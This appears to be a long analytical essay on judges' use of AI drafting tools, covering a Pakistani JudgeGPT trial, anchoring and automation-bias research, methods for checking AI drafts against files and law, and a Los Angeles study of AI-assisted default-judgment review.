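The design has some predictable weaknesses. Keyword search can miss a case that makes the same point in different words, so a judge who asks about faded paint might not get the leading decision on fair wear and tear. The library, as the paper describes it, has no rulings from after 2024. The fixed instruction also lets the model rely on "current Pakistan law" in general, so part of an answer can come from its training and have no footnote. The model may also fail to follow the instruction to cite only the supplied cases. The developers' training course warned judges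 about hallucinated citations.

JudgeGPT has a library of law but not the case file, the reverse of Merlin, so judges paste in the evidence or describe it. The draft's account of the facts can therefore be no more complete than what the judge chooses to enter.

### How training affected use

The trial included 1,559 volunteer judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary, from 118 district courts. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 to receive JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, 180 to receive JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 to receive only the general course. The first group was much larger because demand was high and the academy asked for more places with the full training.

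That training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the output against its sources. The training greatly increased use. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges with only the general course.

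However, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said in the follow-up survey that they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, and the targeted course raised this share by about 13 percentage points. The trial therefore largely compares a purpose-built tool and training with whatever chatbots judges were already using.

Use of JudgeGPT has also declined, from 692 active users in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 accounts. Judges may have moved to newer chatbots, or the tool may have been less useful once the course was over.

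### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the judges' prompts by task. The shares below are averages over 805 judges, so heavy users count no more than light ones.

| Task | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| Open questions about the law | 39.7% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 16.7% |
| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding cases and statutes | 11.8% |
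| Advice on how to decide a case | 7.8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4.2% |
| Personal and other uses | 2.0% |
| Criticising arguments | 1.5% |
| Translation | 1.1% |

Most of the questions judges asked the tool were general ones about law and procedure. The targeted course treated such questions as a risky use because the answers are prone to hallucination and take effort to verify. Judges who took that course asked fewer of them than judges who took the general course, and used the tool more for editing and summarising.

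The researchers also classified the role each judge gave the model. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, about a fifth of requests delegated substantive judging, and the paper confirms this. With each judge weighted equally, the average share was 18.1%, and for half of the judges it was 12.5% or less. In these requests, a judge supplied the facts or a document and left the model to choose the result, work out the reasons or write the opinion. One judge asked whether to grant bail to a man accused of smuggling, whose name an investigator had inserted in the case. JudgeGPT had received about 378,000 prompts by May 2026, so if the share stayed at a fifth, about 75,000 of them were of this kind.

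The true figure could be higher, because the researchers gave the classifying model "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a task in which the judge has already done all the thinking. A judge who types only that leaves the reasons to the model. The true figure could also be lower, since a judge may have reached a decision without typing it. Judges given the targeted course more often specified the result they wanted, but they also used the tool several times as much, so they may well have delegated more decisions in total.

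### Whether courts resolved more cases

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT with targeted training led to about 1,848 more resolved cases a year in a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had received both. This is 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases. In a district at the 25th percentile of exposure, where 6.7% of judges were trained, the estimated gain is 616 cases.

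These figures don't come from comparing the trial's three groups. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the latest figures were for 2024, while the two smaller groups started their courses in February 2025. The researchers therefore used only the 487 judges who began targeted training in March 2024. They calculated what share of each district's judges this was, and looked at whether districts with a larger share had a larger increase in resolved cases. In simplified form, their equation is:

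cases resolved = β × (share of judges trained, counted only in 2024) + district effect + year effect + staffing

The district effect accounts for some courts always being busier, and the year effect for changes that affect the whole country equally. The estimate of β, the predicted gain if every judge in a district had the training, is 9,239, and 20% of that is 1,848. The result held when the researchers left out one region at a time, and they found no significant differences between districts with high and low shares before the trial. But random assignment decided only which volunteers trained first, not how many judges volunteered in each district. There is also just one year of follow-up.

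That year was also unusual, with Pakistan's district courts closing 4.96 million cases in 2024, up from 3.30 million in 2023. The researchers estimate that the 487 judges account for roughly 225,000 additional cases, or about a seventh of the increase, so something else must explain most of it. If that other cause was stronger in districts with more trained judges, the estimate of JudgeGPT's effect would include part of the other cause's effect.

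The estimate also implies a surprisingly large gain for each judge, which Mehmood and colleagues calculate as 38.5 more resolved cases a month, a third above the normal 115. Between March and August 2024, however, JudgeGPT accounts averaged only about ten conversations a month. Each conversation would have had to lead to nearly four extra resolved cases, while judges reported no significant change in their hours of research or administration. This isn't impossible, since one good template can serve many similar cases, but case counts for individual judges would make it easier to believe.

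The published summary statistics also give a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share can't be more than 1. This may only be a labelling mistake, but the whole estimate depends on that variable, so the researchers should explain it.

The return of $38.50 per dollar in The Decoder's headline depends on the same estimate. The calculation assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT can do the work of ten and that the state pays two fewer salaries. It leaves out the labour cost of building and maintaining the system, and the trial provided no evidence of a court managing with fewer judges.

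### Appeals and the quality of the opinions

The estimated appeal rate fell slightly, by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases for a 20-point increase in the share of trained judges, from an average of 19.35. The decline is less than 1% and isn't statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. The lack of a clear rise is more informative, because more losing parties might have appealed if judges had simply become hastier. But the appeal rate doesn't measure how often judgments are overturned, and it's an imperfect guide to their quality because a poor litigant may not appeal a wrong judgment and a rich one may appeal a sound one. These were also appeals within the district courts, and it could take years to learn how often the High Courts overturn the judgments.

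The researchers could compare the trial groups directly on the opinions themselves. They collected about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted through the courses and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge without being told which was which. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. The comparison covers only 259 judges, and the 17-point gap has a standard error of about nine points. A joint test of both JudgeGPT groups, designed for samples in which assignment only weakly predicts use, did not rule out zero effect (p = 0.194).

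Two Pakistani lawyers each graded 90 of the pairs to check the model's verdicts. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). Neither rate is especially high, given that chance would produce 50%. The lawyers and the model also read only the opinions, without the evidence, so they could judge whether an account of the facts was clear but not whether it was true.

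It is also uncertain whether the targeted course led judges to put more AI-written text in their opinions. Detection software classified 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated. The estimated increase was 8.5 percentage points with the targeted course and 28 with the general one, but both estimates are imprecise, and the joint test again couldn't rule out zero effect (p = 0.16 in the results table, 0.194 in the paper's text). If trained judges did write better opinions, the cause may have been AI editing, better research or the course itself. No group took the targeted course without JudgeGPT, so the trial can't separate the effect of the course from that of the tool.

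## Keeping the judge's view independent of the draft

A draft can be accurate in every sentence and still determine who wins. In the tenant's deposit case, one draft might begin with the fresh paint on the day she moved in and the marks on three walls when she left, and present the question as whether she returned the flat in the condition she received it. Another might begin with her six years in the flat, and present the question as whether a landlord may charge for paint that has reached the end of its normal life. All these facts can be true, and a clerk who checked every citation would pass both drafts. But a judge who has read only the first will probably go straight to the cost of repainting, while a judge who has read only the second will question why the landlord kept any of the deposit.

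Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible Judgments*, uses the term "micro-judgments" for choices such as which filing to read first, how to order the events and which facts deserve most attention. None of them is a ruling, but each makes some conclusions easier to reach, so much of the decision is made before the judge formally considers it. Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, points out that law clerks' memos have always involved such choices. Current AI tools make them in seconds and show only the polished answer. She considers the resulting mixture of the judge's biases and the tool's far more dangerous than hallucinations. That ranking is hard to verify, but a database search won't reveal a slanted chronology as it would a fake case.

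The judge's own question can add to the slant, as with Rodriguez's request for evidence on only one side. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, says this suits lawyers, who have a position to argue, but warns that it can magnify a judge's confirmation bias if she uses the tool before reading the record.

### How each bias would show in chambers

Automation bias would show up as errors the judge could have caught. For example, a signed judgment might repeat the wrong moving-out date from the draft, even though the right date is on page 3 of the file. A court could look for such errors by comparing a sample of signed judgments with their files.

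Anchoring leaves less evidence, because the judgment may contain no mistakes. The judge may have opened every exhibit and rewritten most of the sentences, yet kept the draft's order of issues and awarded within $100 of its figure. Detecting anchoring requires knowing what she would have decided without the draft, which chambers don't normally record.

Medical researchers have dealt with the problem by collecting unaided opinions as well. In the experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with an AI prediction. The researchers counted automation bias when a pathologist's own estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold but the AI prediction and the pathologist's assisted answer were both wrong. They defined anchoring as a systematic shift towards the AI prediction, and measured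 reliance on the AI with a formula that would also work for damages:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − draft| + |final − own|)

A judge who would have awarded the tenant $2,000 reads a draft that proposes $1,200 and settles on $1,400. She has moved $600 of the $800 between her figure and the draft's, so her reliance is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. A score of 0 would mean she kept her own figure, and 1 would mean she adopted the draft's.

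A high score doesn't prove bias, because the draft may have reminded the judge of an unpaid cleaning bill that justified changing her figure. To tell persuasion from anchoring, researchers have to vary the draft's figure for reasons unrelated to the case and see whether judges' awards change with it.

### What experiments on judges have found

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports a similar experiment with 167 US federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a plaintiff whom a delivery truck had badly injured. The defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to decide the damages. Half of them simply chose an amount. The other half first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for this kind of claim in federal court. Almost all of them rejected the motion, which was plainly hopeless.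 They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who had never seen the motion. Reading and rejecting a bad argument seems to have lowered the average award by 29%.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's 2015 article *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* reviews this and later experiments. In one, administrative law judges set compensation for a worker whose boss had racially abused and then fired her. The median award was $6,250 when she mentioned a similar case on a television court show, and $50,000 when she also mentioned that the plaintiff on the show had received $415,300. Asking judges to explain their awards did not weaken the effect. The duty to give reasons may therefore not protect a judge from the draft's influence, although some research on other decision-makers has found that having to explain a choice does help.

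Rachlinski and colleagues concede that most of these anchors could have carried some information. A motion claiming that a case is worth under $75,000 might suggest that the injury is less serious than it sounds. The exception is a German experiment in which judges rolled two dice before sentencing an imaginary robber, and the total influenced the sentence. But rolling dice before sentencing is unusual, and the participants may not have taken the exercise seriously. Evidence from real courts is harder to interpret but in one respect closer to drafting. In Maryland, officials' mistakes on sentencing forms produced erroneous recommendations, which influenced the sentences judges imposed.

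All of this concerns numbers. Whether an AI draft can also influence who wins depends partly on why anchoring happens, and psychologists disagree about that. One theory is that an anchor directs attention to information that fits it. For example, people who consider whether the average textbook costs some absurdly high price start thinking of expensive textbooks. On this theory, a draft in the landlord's favour would bring to mind the evidence for the landlord and could change the result. Another theory, from Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, is that an anchor distorts only how people convert an impression into a number. In their experiments, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight, but their estimates of its height did not change. If this theory fully explains anchoring, a draft might distort the damages but leave the judge's view of liability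 intact.

### How often judges follow algorithmic advice

Courts have much more experience with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and find that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. How often they wrongly predicted that a defendant would, or would not, reoffend did not differ significantly from judges without the recommendations. Three research teams report that judges often override such advice, and a study of sentencing in Virginia found that its influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest that judges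 over-rely on the scores.

The 70% figure doesn't show how much the advice influenced judges unless we know how often they would have reached the same result without it. If they would have done so in 68% of cases, the advice had very little influence, but if they would have done so in 40%, it had a lot. Judges' own accounts may not help either. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews and exercises with eight judges who used the same assessment, and cautions that a tool may influence judges who say they don't follow it closely. The sample is small, and the caution is an inference about what judges might not notice in themselves.

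Judges don't always improve a decision by overriding advice. In one study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently by using relevant details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. A court that measured independence by counting overrides would credit both groups.

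Risk scores differ from reasoned drafts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi expressly exclude document generation from their review. The Public Safety Assessment combines nine factors into a score, which a judge can quickly disregard and then write her own reasons. A full draft already contains the findings, the law and an answer to the losing party's best argument, so rejecting it means writing a replacement. This gives a tired judge with 12 more files a considerable reason to agree with the draft. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that fluent, humanlike text also encourages professionals to defer to it, which is plausible, but she doesn't test it experimentally. A draft does give a judge more to object to than a score, so its reasons might occasionally provoke disagreement. On balance, judges would probably follow drafts more readily than scores, but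 the risk-score research can't establish this.

### An experiment with full drafts

We found no experiment in which judges decide cases with and without a full AI draft, though one may exist. The Pakistani trial came closest in scale, but it randomised access to a chatbot and a course, not to drafts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the Los Angeles study, gave some reviewers AI recommendations on separate legal requirements rather than a reasoned draft.

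A good experiment would need to allow for close cases having no agreed right answer. Risk-score researchers can wait to see who reoffends, but no later event shows whether the landlord should have won. One solution is to prepare two drafts for each file, one in favour of each side, and have experts confirm that both are accurate. The researchers then randomly assign each judge one of the drafts or no draft. If 60% of judges find for the tenant after reading her draft and 40% after reading the landlord's, the researchers can conclude that the choice of draft shifted the result by 20 percentage points, without having to know who should have won.

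The experiment needn't be very large. By the standard formula, about 390 decisions per draft would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55%. If each judge decided six files, 130 judges would be enough for that comparison, fewer than Guthrie and colleagues recruited, and the group without drafts would need another 65. The harder part would be getting judges to read six realistic files, so small claims would be a sensible place to start.

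The researchers should also ask half the judges to write down a provisional decision before they see a draft. If this protects their independence, the gap between the two drafts should narrow. But the gap would also narrow if judges merely became stubborn. To test whether judges still change their minds when they should, a few files should include a decisive document that is easy to miss and that the draft correctly points out. Other drafts could contain a deliberate factual mistake to measure automation bias separately.

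The design of a trial can also change how judges respond, a problem that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) raises about trials of algorithmic advice in general. Judges who find three planted errors in a morning will read the fourth draft with unusual suspicion. Planted errors should therefore be rare, and some judges should get none.

### Three orders of work

Judges already use AI both before and after reaching a conclusion. Mehmood and colleagues classed about a fifth of Pakistani judges' prompts as tasks in which the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion. Roughly as many prompts left the substance to the model.

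Starting from a draft and editing it saves the most time. It also gives the judge a quick overview of an unfamiliar file and may draw her attention to an argument she would have missed. But her first impression of the case then comes from the draft, and anything she reads later that points the other way has to change her mind. Judges who start with a clerk's memo take the same risk, but clerks have different habits, whereas hundreds of judges may use the same model. If it tended to favour landlords, that would affect all their judgments. Starting from a draft seems acceptable when only one result is realistically open, as in a properly documented debt claim that nobody defends. In a contested case, it lets the draft influence the judge's view too much.

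The judge can instead reach a provisional decision and then ask for a draft. Rodriguez sometimes works this way, and Minnesota Lawyer (2026) quotes him saying he does his own preparation and uses the tool as "an extra set of eyes". The judge has to read the file first, so the tool saves her time only on the writing. But the result is her own, and she can compare the draft with it. She might spend five minutes on a note giving the result, the two or three findings it depends on, any figure she would award, and what would change her mind. For the deposit case, "Tenant wins, $2,000, fading is ordinary wear, unless the photographs show damage" is enough. If the note is dated, it would also be evidence that she decided before asking for the draft, which was the crucial point in the Colombian case.

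The drawback of having a judge note her provisional view before she sees the draft is that people defend positions they have written down. The tool won't correct this, because it can write reasons even for a result that "won't write", meaning one the judge would find she couldn't justify if she wrote the reasons herself. One possible remedy is a draft that reaches the opposite result. A simpler precaution is for the judge to leave the result out of her note until she has read both sides' evidence, so that her provisional view isn't just her impression after the first brief.

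The judge can also write everything herself and use a chatbot only to check the finished text for inconsistencies, as Birss does. It might flag, for example, that the tenant moved in six years ago according to paragraph 12 but four years ago according to paragraph 40. Birss says of the chatbot, "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me." Law360 reports his view that clerks and assistants can do a similar job, but the chatbot takes seconds.

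This order preserves the discipline of writing and prevents the software from framing the case. It saves no drafting time, which is a serious drawback for a court with a backlog but a minor one for an appeal judge whose reasons will bind other courts. Software that compares a judgment only with itself also can't detect that the landlord's inspection report is missing if the judgment never mentions it. And if the tool finds a real contradiction in the reasoning, the judge is by then most committed to the result and most tempted to fix only the wording.

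For contested cases in busy courts, having the judge decide before the AI drafts seems the best compromise. Where the reasons will make law, the extra hours the judge would spend writing them herself are probably worth it. The anchoring experiments support hiding the draft's figure from the judge until she has chosen her own, but they don't measure how much independence she keeps under any of these approaches.

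### Braswell's checkpoints

Braswell wants software that interrupts the judge at points where bias is likely to enter. She already uses standing instructions and prompts to make AI tools pause and question her, but finds that they work inconsistently and that she has to remember to set them up. She proposes building four kinds of checkpoint into the tools.

The first has the judge frame the issue herself before the system offers anything, then shows her version next to the parties'. If hers follows the landlord's brief almost word for word, she can consider whether that framing is right or whether she has anchored on it. The second records her tentative view after she first goes through the case and shows it to her again later, so that she can see whether her analysis tested her instinct or only found reasons to support it.

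A third checkpoint flags facts she seems to be assuming and checks whether the record supports them. She may have assumed that the landlord painted just before the tenancy began, though nobody gave evidence about it. The last checkpoint looks for patterns in her earlier decisions, such as always crediting the same authority or leaning one way too often. Its results need the most careful reading, because a pattern can have more than one explanation. If a judge finds for tenants in 80% of deposit cases, she may favour tenants, or landlords in her district may keep deposits on weak grounds, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

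Braswell warns that a system that points out gaps could lead the judge outside the record and the parties' arguments, so she suggests confining it to material such as their submissions. That would protect the parties from evidence they never had a chance to answer, but if applied strictly, it would also stop the tool from pointing out a binding precedent that both sides had missed. She also warns that a badly built checkpoint could harden a judge's first instinct or make judges falsely confident that they have dealt with their bias. Because the tool's observations are themselves imperfect micro-judgments, she wants it to raise questions and leave the conclusions to the judge. Its prompts should take only seconds and be infrequent, because a judge who gets one at every step will stop reading them.

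Braswell's strictest condition is confidentiality. A file of a judge's first instincts and habits records the judge's deliberations, and Braswell would treat it like private notes and draft opinions. She would bar its use for analytics or for profiles of how judges decide, which lawyers would pay well for.

Braswell reports no trial of the proposal and says that designers should validate the checkpoints before anyone assumes they work. Her confidentiality rule makes validation harder, because the best evidence would be real judges' stored first instincts alongside their final decisions. Volunteers working on closed or invented cases could provide such evidence without exposing anyone's deliberations in a live case.

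## Checking the draft against the file and the law

An instruction to review an AI draft does little good unless it specifies which parts of the draft to check against which sources. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) describes a US law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams, who works for a New York appeal court, blames the policy for requiring verification without specifying how much checking the tool and task needed.

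A judge who has reached her own view can check the draft in the order below. Each kind of statement has its own typical error and can usually be checked in much less time than it would take to decide the case again.

| Part of the draft | Typical error | Cheapest reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and procedural history | A party who has left the case, or a hearing that never took place | The court's own register of filings and hearings |
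| Each factual statement | A detail with no source, or a guess restated as a fact | Open the cited page and read the lines around the passage |
| Each quotation | One or two changed words | Search the source for the exact words |
| Each authority: does it exist? | An invented case, or a real citation under the wrong name | Look up the citation and compare the names |
| Each authority: does it say this? | A real case cited for a point it didn't decide | Read the cited passage |
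| Each authority: is it still good law? | An overruled case or an amended statute | A citator for cases, the version in force for statutes |
| Arguments and exceptions | The losing side's best point is missing | A list made from the briefs and the statute |
| The order | A sum that differs from the reasons or exceeds the claim | Recalculate it and compare it with the claim |

### From the parties to the quotations

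The judge checks the procedural history first because this takes a few minutes, and a draft that gets it wrong should go back before anyone spends an hour on the case law. Models sometimes add what a document of that type normally contains, even if it didn't happen. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report an audit of three commercial tools that write up medical consultations, two of which described a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls. Similarly, a draft judgment might say that the court heard both parties when the landlord never appeared, a mistake the judge would find by checking the register.

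When a judge checks a factual statement, the lines around the cited passage matter because drafters tend to remove uncertainty. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found that "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. People wrote those notes, so the mistake is not limited to AI. If a tenant testified that she thought the landlord had painted just before she moved in, a draft may state that he did. The citation will still lead to the right page, so checking the page number alone won't reveal the change. A statement without a citation needs a source or should be removed.

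Software can speed up this step by marking passages in the original document. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 206 law students, who answered questions about three legal complaints. Students whose copies had AI highlighting finished about 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality, while a one-sentence AI summary made no difference. Students with both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with only highlighting. The researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had approved the AI summary, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the tool highlights the wrong passages.

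Quotations are the easiest part of a draft to check by machine, though among the hardest to check by eye. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" becomes one that "resides within those exclusions". A reader would hardly notice the change, but a search of the source for the exact words would fail. If the source is a scan, the search can also fail because the text recognition garbled a word, so someone should look at the page before calling the quotation false. An exact quotation can still mislead if it stops just before "unless", so the reviewer should also read the text that follows it.

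### Three checks for each authority

A cited case may not exist even if its volume and page number lead to a real one. Liu and colleagues mention a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A failed search doesn't prove that a case was invented, either. In their tests, 132 genuine citations returned no result from CourtListener, a large free database of US court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinations, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. When a free database has no entry, the next step is to search a commercial one.

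A judge needs to check every citation, not just a sample. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The share of invented or misnamed cases fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If a draft has 30 citations and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one bad citation is 1 − 0.9877³⁰, or about 31%, at the lowest of these rates and 87% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models or tools with a legal database may do better, but the error rate would have to be extremely low before a judge could safely skip the check. The newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

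Someone has to read the cited passage to find out whether a case supports the draft. Software can help, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because official page numbers are often available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis. Across all error types, it caught 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, an AI agent running the model Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its flags but missed more than a third of the errors.

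The researchers had planted errors in half of the excerpts. In a cleaner draft, an even larger share of the flags would be false, because there would be fewer real errors and just as many genuine citations to flag by mistake. Such a checker is useful for deciding which citations to open first, but the ones it doesn't flag may still be wrong.

The last check is whether the authority is still good law. CourtListener doesn't provide this information, so US judges need a citator, a commercial service that lists later decisions citing a case and marks those that overruled or limited it. This check is especially important with tools that have a fixed library, such as JudgeGPT. For a statute, the judge needs the version in force on the date that matters in the case, which may not be the current one.

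Authorities that the draft takes from a party's brief need the same checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a case in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught nonexistent decisions in the lawyer's filing. The court relied on them in its order, and an appeal court vacated the order.

### Why an omission is harder to catch

Suppose a draft in the deposit case cites an invented precedent and leaves out the landlord's argument that the tenant smoked indoors. The judge can search for the precedent's name and number, but nothing in the draft points to the missing argument. Williams argues that finding such a gap requires redoing the work, so reviewing the output can't be sufficient "even in principle". He cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's appeal courts.

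A judge can check a draft for omissions without redoing all the work, but she needs a list of what it should cover, drawn from sources other than the draft. The briefs supply most of it. As she reads the file, before she opens the draft, she can note each side's arguments, the exhibits they rely on and every "unless" or "except" in the statute. Then she looks for each item in the draft. The list won't include a controlling case that neither side cited, so finding one takes a separate legal search.

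Research on summaries suggests that this step deserves more time than it usually gets. *ARC* (2025) tested how well models summarise Canadian legal opinions, and every model left out some of the important arguments, which are spread thinly through long texts. According to *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), such omissions can be a larger problem than statements the source doesn't support.

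Asking a second model whether a draft leaves anything out doesn't help much. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a shortened copy, and they often failed to identify what was missing, although simple rules could have solved the task. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) asked 13 models to judge statements about Korean legal materials, such as summaries of decisions, some of which left out essential content. Failure to notice these omissions was one of the main risks it found.

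The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes of consultations, removed one fact from some and added or altered a fact in others, and had models score each flawed note and its accurate twin. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. Across eight designs, the models scored it lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Different wording and repeated votes made little difference. The models ran without extended reasoning, to reflect typical budgets, so these results don't show the best that models can do.

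Changing the task helped more. When the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single, more elaborate prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, so a court could use them only in addition to the judge's own list.

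Both methods also failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The same problem is likely in judgments. A draft may mention the landlord's smoking argument when it summarises his case but never answer it, and a search for "smoking" would then wrongly suggest that the draft had dealt with it. The judge should check where the draft deals with each item, without counting mentions in the procedural history.

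It is less clear that people find omissions harder to spot than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, says omissions may be harder to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. If judges are similar, they catch more invented cases than missing arguments because a database search works even when the reader suspects nothing, not because invented cases look suspicious. Judges have no equivalent check for a missing argument until someone writes the list.

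### The order, and an audit in Los Angeles

The judge checks the order last because it depends on the findings. If the findings entitle the tenant to her $2,000 less $150 for cleaning, the order must be for $1,850, name the right person as the payer, and set a deadline. The judge should also check that the sum doesn't exceed what the tenant claimed. This takes a minute or two, and the order is the part of the judgment that officials will enforce.

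Courts do miss such errors, at least when nobody opposes the claim. The Stanford and Los Angeles Superior Court study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, began with an audit of 188 cases filed in 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year, and they have about four minutes for each file, which averages 55 pages.

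Trained law students compared each file with a detailed list of legal requirements. Three students reviewed every case separately, and the majority answer counted as correct. The researchers sorted the defects by their consequences:

- In 4% of cases, a defect should have barred judgment altogether, for example because the claim was too old or the file lacked essential evidence.
- In 10%, the company had asked for more in its request for judgment than in its original complaint, so the court should have reduced the sum.
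- In 32%, the company should have had to amend its papers before getting judgment.

One case can have several defects, so these percentages shouldn't be added together. About half the sample came from requests for judgment, whether or not the court granted them. The court had rejected none of those requests on the grounds the audit checked, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. The researchers think Los Angeles alone may issue more than a thousand such erroneous judgments a year, which is plausible, since 4% of 30,000 is 1,200.

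### How the Default Assistant handles quotations

The team then built the Default Assistant, which checks a file against seven requirements and recommends an answer for each. It breaks the requirements into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the borrower's last payment.

Text-recognition software converts the file, including scans and tables, into searchable text, and the program stores it page by page. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then picks out the quotations and tables needed to answer the question, without yet answering it. Ordinary software looks for each extract in the file, allowing for small differences, and replaces the model's version with words copied from the document. It discards any extract it can't find. GPT-4.1 then receives the remaining passages and writes "Satisfied" or "Not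 Satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage on its original page.

An invented quotation is therefore very unlikely to reach the reviewer, and small misquotations are corrected beforehand. The design protects less well against the other errors. The search may miss a page, although this was rare during development, and the model may draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine passage. Suppose a company swears that the last payment was in December 2022, but an account statement on a page the search missed shows it was in 2018. The recommendation could quote the file accurately and still be wrong about whether the company sued within the four-year limit.

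### What the tool changed

In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the Default Assistant. Both groups had the same files and checklist, and the software counted any unanswered requirement as satisfied. The analysis covers 408 case reviews, 204 per group. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each should have produced 792, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

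Assisted reviewers were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, so the share of wrong answers fell by nearly half. Time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, from about 49 seconds to 37.

The gains varied widely. Errors fell by 62% on the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, 48% on the debtor's address and 47% on the last payment. These three checks require searching many pages for a particular fact, and reviewers also completed them 30% to 34% faster. On the chain of title, the series of sales through which the company came to own the debt, accuracy rose from 88% to 93%, but this wasn't statistically significant, and both groups found only half of the six defects.

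Average accuracy also hides which kind of error became rarer. The requirement on the last payment, which includes the time limit for suing, had 32 defects in 204 reviews. Two published rates are enough to reconstruct what happened:

recall = defects found ÷ all defects

precision = defects found ÷ all flags raised

| Last payment and time limit | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (recall × 32) | 0.91 × 32 ≈ 29 | 0.97 × 32 ≈ 31 |
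| Defects missed | 32 − 29 = 3 | 32 − 31 = 1 |
| Flags raised (defects found ÷ precision) | 29 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 71 | 31 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 54 |
| False flags | 71 − 29 = 42 | 54 − 31 = 23 |
| Total errors | 3 + 42 = 45 | 1 + 23 = 24 |
| Accuracy | 159 ÷ 204 ≈ 78% | 180 ÷ 204 ≈ 88% |

The last row matches the accuracy figures in the study. Of the 21 errors that the tool seems to have prevented, 19 were false alarms. Preventing false alarms saves staff from chasing defects that don't exist and companies from unjustified delay. But the tool did little for the absent defendants, because reviewers found nearly all the real defects without it.

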